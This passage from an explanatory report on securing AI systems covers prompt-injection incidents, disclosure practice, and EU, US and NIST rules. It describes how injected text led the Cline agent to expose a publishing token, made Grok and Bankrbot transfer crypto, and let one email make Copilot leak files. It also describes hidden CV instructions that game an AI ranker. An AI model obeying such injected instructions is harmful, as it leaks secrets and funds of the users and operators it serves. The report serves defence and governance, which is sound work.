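Eight days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an outside monitoring service flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though some of these may have been automated or repeated.

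The known harm was small. Rizwan reports that the rest of the package was unchanged and that nobody accessed user data. An outside researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) also rated the impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. The attacker could have used the same token to publish something far worse.

The attacker exploited the stolen token, but the evidence that prompt injection led to its theft is less direct. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. Khan tested his method on a copy of Cline's code, not on Cline's own repository, and nobody has publicly identified who published the package.

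Cline's containment failed because staff checked a list of tokens instead of testing the token itself. The company now requires staff to test that an old credential no longer works. It has also removed the AI agent, stopped using long-lived npm tokens and begun setting deadlines for answering security reports. The deadlines may matter most, since Cline had 39 days to fix the flaw between Khan's report and his publication.

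Another prompt injection had a larger direct cost. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker used a Morse code message to make two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer digital tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. That account is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than the detailed record of the Cline case.

### Reporting a flaw before criminals use it

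A vulnerability disclosure programme lets outsiders report weaknesses privately. The operator publishes a contact address, says what researchers may test, and promises to reply within a set time. The researcher usually agrees to delay publication while the operator works on a fix. Some operators also pay rewards, as Anthropic did for jailbreaks of its classifiers.

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how this can work. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot send confidential information from a user's files to an attacker, without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give the timeline:

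- January 2025: Aim Labs builds a working demonstration and reports it privately to Microsoft.
- April: early repairs are under way.
- May: Microsoft fixes the flaw on its own servers.
- 11 June: Microsoft and Aim Labs publish the flaw.

SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the M365 Copilot information disclosure flaw critical but told customers they didn't need to do anything. The official record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists exploitation as unproven.

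Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak on the real product, and there is no known victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, but they report no evidence that criminals used it. Customers were still exposed for about four months after the report, and the lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody else found the flaw.

Reports about AI systems need information that ordinary vulnerability reports don't. A jailbreak that works in 7 of 20 attempts might fail when the operator tries it once, which might lead the operator to close the report. The researcher should therefore include the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, and the number of attempts. A company that rents a model from a provider also has to pass the report on to that provider, because other customers may have the same weakness.

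### Sharing attacks without helping attackers

Operators can also share what they learn with each other. CoSAI calls information sharing one of defenders' greatest advantages, and suggests contributing to the AI Incident Database and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. It also supports STIX, a standard format that lets security software exchange descriptions of attacks. Other operators need the text of a malicious prompt, or at least a good description of the method, to recognise reworded versions of it. Peng and colleagues showed that one example of a jailbreak can be enough to train a useful defence.

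Before sharing the prompts, the operator has to remove any customers' names or confidential documents they contain. CoSAI says this extra work discourages many companies from sharing.

A more serious objection to publishing incident reports is that attackers read them too. A vendor can fix a flaw in one program before anyone publishes it, but a jailbreak may also work on other models whose developers have had no warning, and it may have no complete fix. Publishing the exact prompt would then give unskilled attackers a working method.

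The Cline case is evidence that keeping a flaw private doesn't always protect users. The published timeline shows a suspected attacker opening test issues by 31 January, nine days before Khan's article. If the attacker stole the token through the AI agent, they must have got in before Cline removed the agent, half an hour after the article appeared, so they probably already knew about the flaw. Khan's article also prompted a repair after more than five weeks of private messages had failed to. Willison criticises Cline for not handling the report promptly.

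Operators can disclose an attack in stages. At first, they can send the complete attack to the provider and to others with the same weakness, and publish only the type of attack and how to detect it. They can release the full example once the affected systems have a fix or another way to limit the harm. If the example is a prompt that helps someone build a weapon, they may decide never to release it.

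## Legal duties and the records that show the work was done

The law can require an operator to protect a model, monitor it and report serious harm, even if the operator calculates that protection costs more than it saves. The most detailed duties are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems.

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A spam filter is in neither group. The entry on credit assessment makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the payment company's fraud model, but they would apply to a bank's credit-scoring model.

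Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer. A provider that builds on another company's model needs a written agreement with that supplier about the information and technical access the supplier will give it.

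### Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity

The law quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

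Article 15 requires the provider's technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks specific to AI. These attacks include poisoning and adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Commission's summary, which isn't legally binding, leaves out "where appropriate", so a reader of the summary alone might think that every high-risk system needs every measure.

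Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy under attack and doesn't require adversarial training. Since the measures it lists include detection and response, a provider could rely on access limits, monitoring and a tested response plan if it can explain why they are enough. But the measures have to suit the risks, and because the Act exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, a calculation that counts only the provider's own losses is a poor defence. For example, if a job applicant hides instructions in a CV so that a language model ranks it first, another applicant loses the job even though the employer may lose very little.

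Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection or jailbreaks. It easily covers prompt injection, because it also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs. It is less clear whether it covers a jailbreak by an authorised user, though the jailbreak may still count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that will support them. Until those standards exist, each provider has to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate". Providers whose products fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can also comply with the cybersecurity provisions, but only those, by meeting that law's requirements.

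### Article 72: monitoring after sale

The provider must also collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still meets Article 15 and the related requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must do this "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough. Much of the data may have to come from deployers, so the provider should arrange access to it before the sale.

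The provider's effort should be proportionate to the risk. Where relevant, the provider must analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, which would matter for agents that pass injected text to each other. The provider must also include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

### Article 73: reporting serious incidents

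A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An attack that causes no such harm doesn't need a report under Article 73. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these deadlines, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

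| What happened | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits. In general, the provider must report as soon as it finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

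If a deployer can't reach the provider, the duty passes to the deployer. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, counts 24 hours without an answer as failing to reach the provider. A deployer therefore needs a contact at the provider who answers at weekends.

Some sectors already have equivalent reporting rules. Providers in those sectors report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the sector's own rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, gives critical infrastructure as an example. Medical devices get similar treatment.

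After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as retraining a model or clearing an agent's memory. The provider's response plan should therefore include saving a copy of the whole system and notifying the authorities before engineers try repairs.

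The reporting deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider with poor monitoring might take months to notice an attack and still report on time. Its compliance would then be most open to challenge under Article 72, which requires post-market monitoring.

### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

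The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. They are outside the chapter the Omnibus names when it explains the delay, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The natural reading is that monitoring and reporting become compulsory on the same later dates, although a provider should get legal advice before relying on this reading.

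If a type of system is already on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus's explanation gives no test for whether retraining counts as a significant change, so a provider might put off adversarial training that its model needs, for fear of triggering all the high-risk requirements.

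Another duty starts sooner and applies to systems that aren't high-risk. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider must plan for foreseeable attempts to bypass those safeguards, including jailbreaks, and correct misuse that it observes or others report. Because the safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, the provider needs test results showing that they work.

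### Retraining an approved medical device

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to an authorised medical device. If every retraining needed its own review, the manufacturer could not respond quickly to a new attack. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance.

The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by its plan without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other modifications may still need one. The plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

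Suppose a manufacturer's plan for a tumour detector allows it to retrain the model every quarter on new scans, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed test set. The current version finds 94%. After researchers publish an attack, the manufacturer trains the model on scans altered by that attack, and its detection rate on ordinary scans falls to 91%, so the manufacturer can't release this version under the plan. Even a version that found 93% might need a new application if the plan mentioned only training on ordinary scans.

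The manufacturer should therefore think about attacks when writing the plan. It can list adversarial training as an intended change, name the attacks it will test against, and state how much accuracy on clean inputs the model may lose. It can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose, such as finding a different disease.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. A manufacturer can choose not to have a plan, but the law still requires the manufacturer to get significant changes reviewed.

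The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't require another assessment.

### Guidance for banks

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

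It recommends that banks validate a model before first using it, by examining its design and data and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Banks then monitor whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise and independence to judge it, and enough influence to get it changed. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

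An urgent need can justify using a model before validation is complete if the bank takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. After an attack, a bank could release an emergency update but let the new model approve only small payments at first.

However, the guidance doesn't discuss deliberate attacks, so a bank would have to add attack tests on its own initiative. Without them, it could compare a fraud model's predictions with last year's payments, find them accurate and never learn that a simple trick defeats the model. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other regulators, announces a planned request for information on how banks use such systems.

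Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

### NIST's unfinished security controls

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. Each adaptation, called an overlay, selects and adjusts controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project page proposes five overlays, for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

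NIST's project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion draft on predictive models, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), but no finished overlay. An operator can use the drafts for ideas, but can't yet claim to comply with an overlay. Even once the overlays are finished, private companies generally won't have to follow them unless a customer's contract requires it.

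### What a reviewer should ask for

An operator needs records to satisfy a regulator and to check its own decisions. An auditor, a customer or a colleague may review them, but the reviewer shouldn't be the person who built or defended the model. This list follows from the work described in the earlier sections, and none of the rules above prescribes it exactly.

| Record | What it should contain | What a weak version looks like |
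|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every model, its owner and version, who supplies its inputs and which systems use its answers | It lists the main fraud model but omits small helper models like Gmail's Magika |
| Threat model | What each likely attacker wants, knows and can change, and any easier route to the same goal | It uses the same paragraph about "malicious actors" for every model |
| Cost calculation | Each number, its source and the value at which the decision would change | It gives one total, based on a share of attacks that somebody guessed |
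| Test results | The attacks used, their settings, the number of attempts, the model version and what the testers knew about the defence | It reports "95% robust" without naming an attack, or uses only the attack from training |
| Monitoring tests | The planted attacks, the stage that missed each one and the number of false alarms | It offers a quiet month as proof that nobody attacked |
| Release and rollback logs | Who approved each version, its data and thresholds, and the date of the last practice rollback | It lists version numbers and a rollback procedure that nobody has tried |
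| Incident reports | When the attack began, when staff detected and contained it, the evidence for its cause, and who must fix what by when | It says "resolved" and gives no times, or blames an employee and stops there |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | The attacks that still work, the expected loss, the signature of someone with authority over the budget, and a review date | The model's developer signs a form that says "low risk" and never expires |

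Records that each look sound may still be inconsistent with one another, which the reviewer can check by following one attack through all of them. If the red team found that splitting payments defeats the fraud model, the cost calculation should use the success rate the team measured. The monitoring tests should include split payments, and the release log should show that staff retested the attack on the next version. The reviewer should also check dates, because a test of version 12 is weak evidence about version 15, even if nobody meant to change how the model handles attacks.

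The reviewer should also trace the most important numbers back to their sources. For example, if the share of attacks comes from an audit that found none, the figure is an upper bound, not a best estimate.

Of these records, the acceptance of remaining risk can most easily become a formality. If the payment company adds its outside control and decides against robust training, the head of payments might accept about 1,500 successful attacks and $750,000 in losses a year, with a review in six months. The form should also state what would trigger an earlier review. Robust training would begin to pay for itself at about 390 attempted attacks a month, so the company could reopen the decision as soon as it estimates from its audits that attacks have reached that rate.

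The complete file would be very useful to an attacker, since it describes which attacks work and what the monitoring misses. The operator should restrict access to it and give most outside readers a version without the working attack examples.
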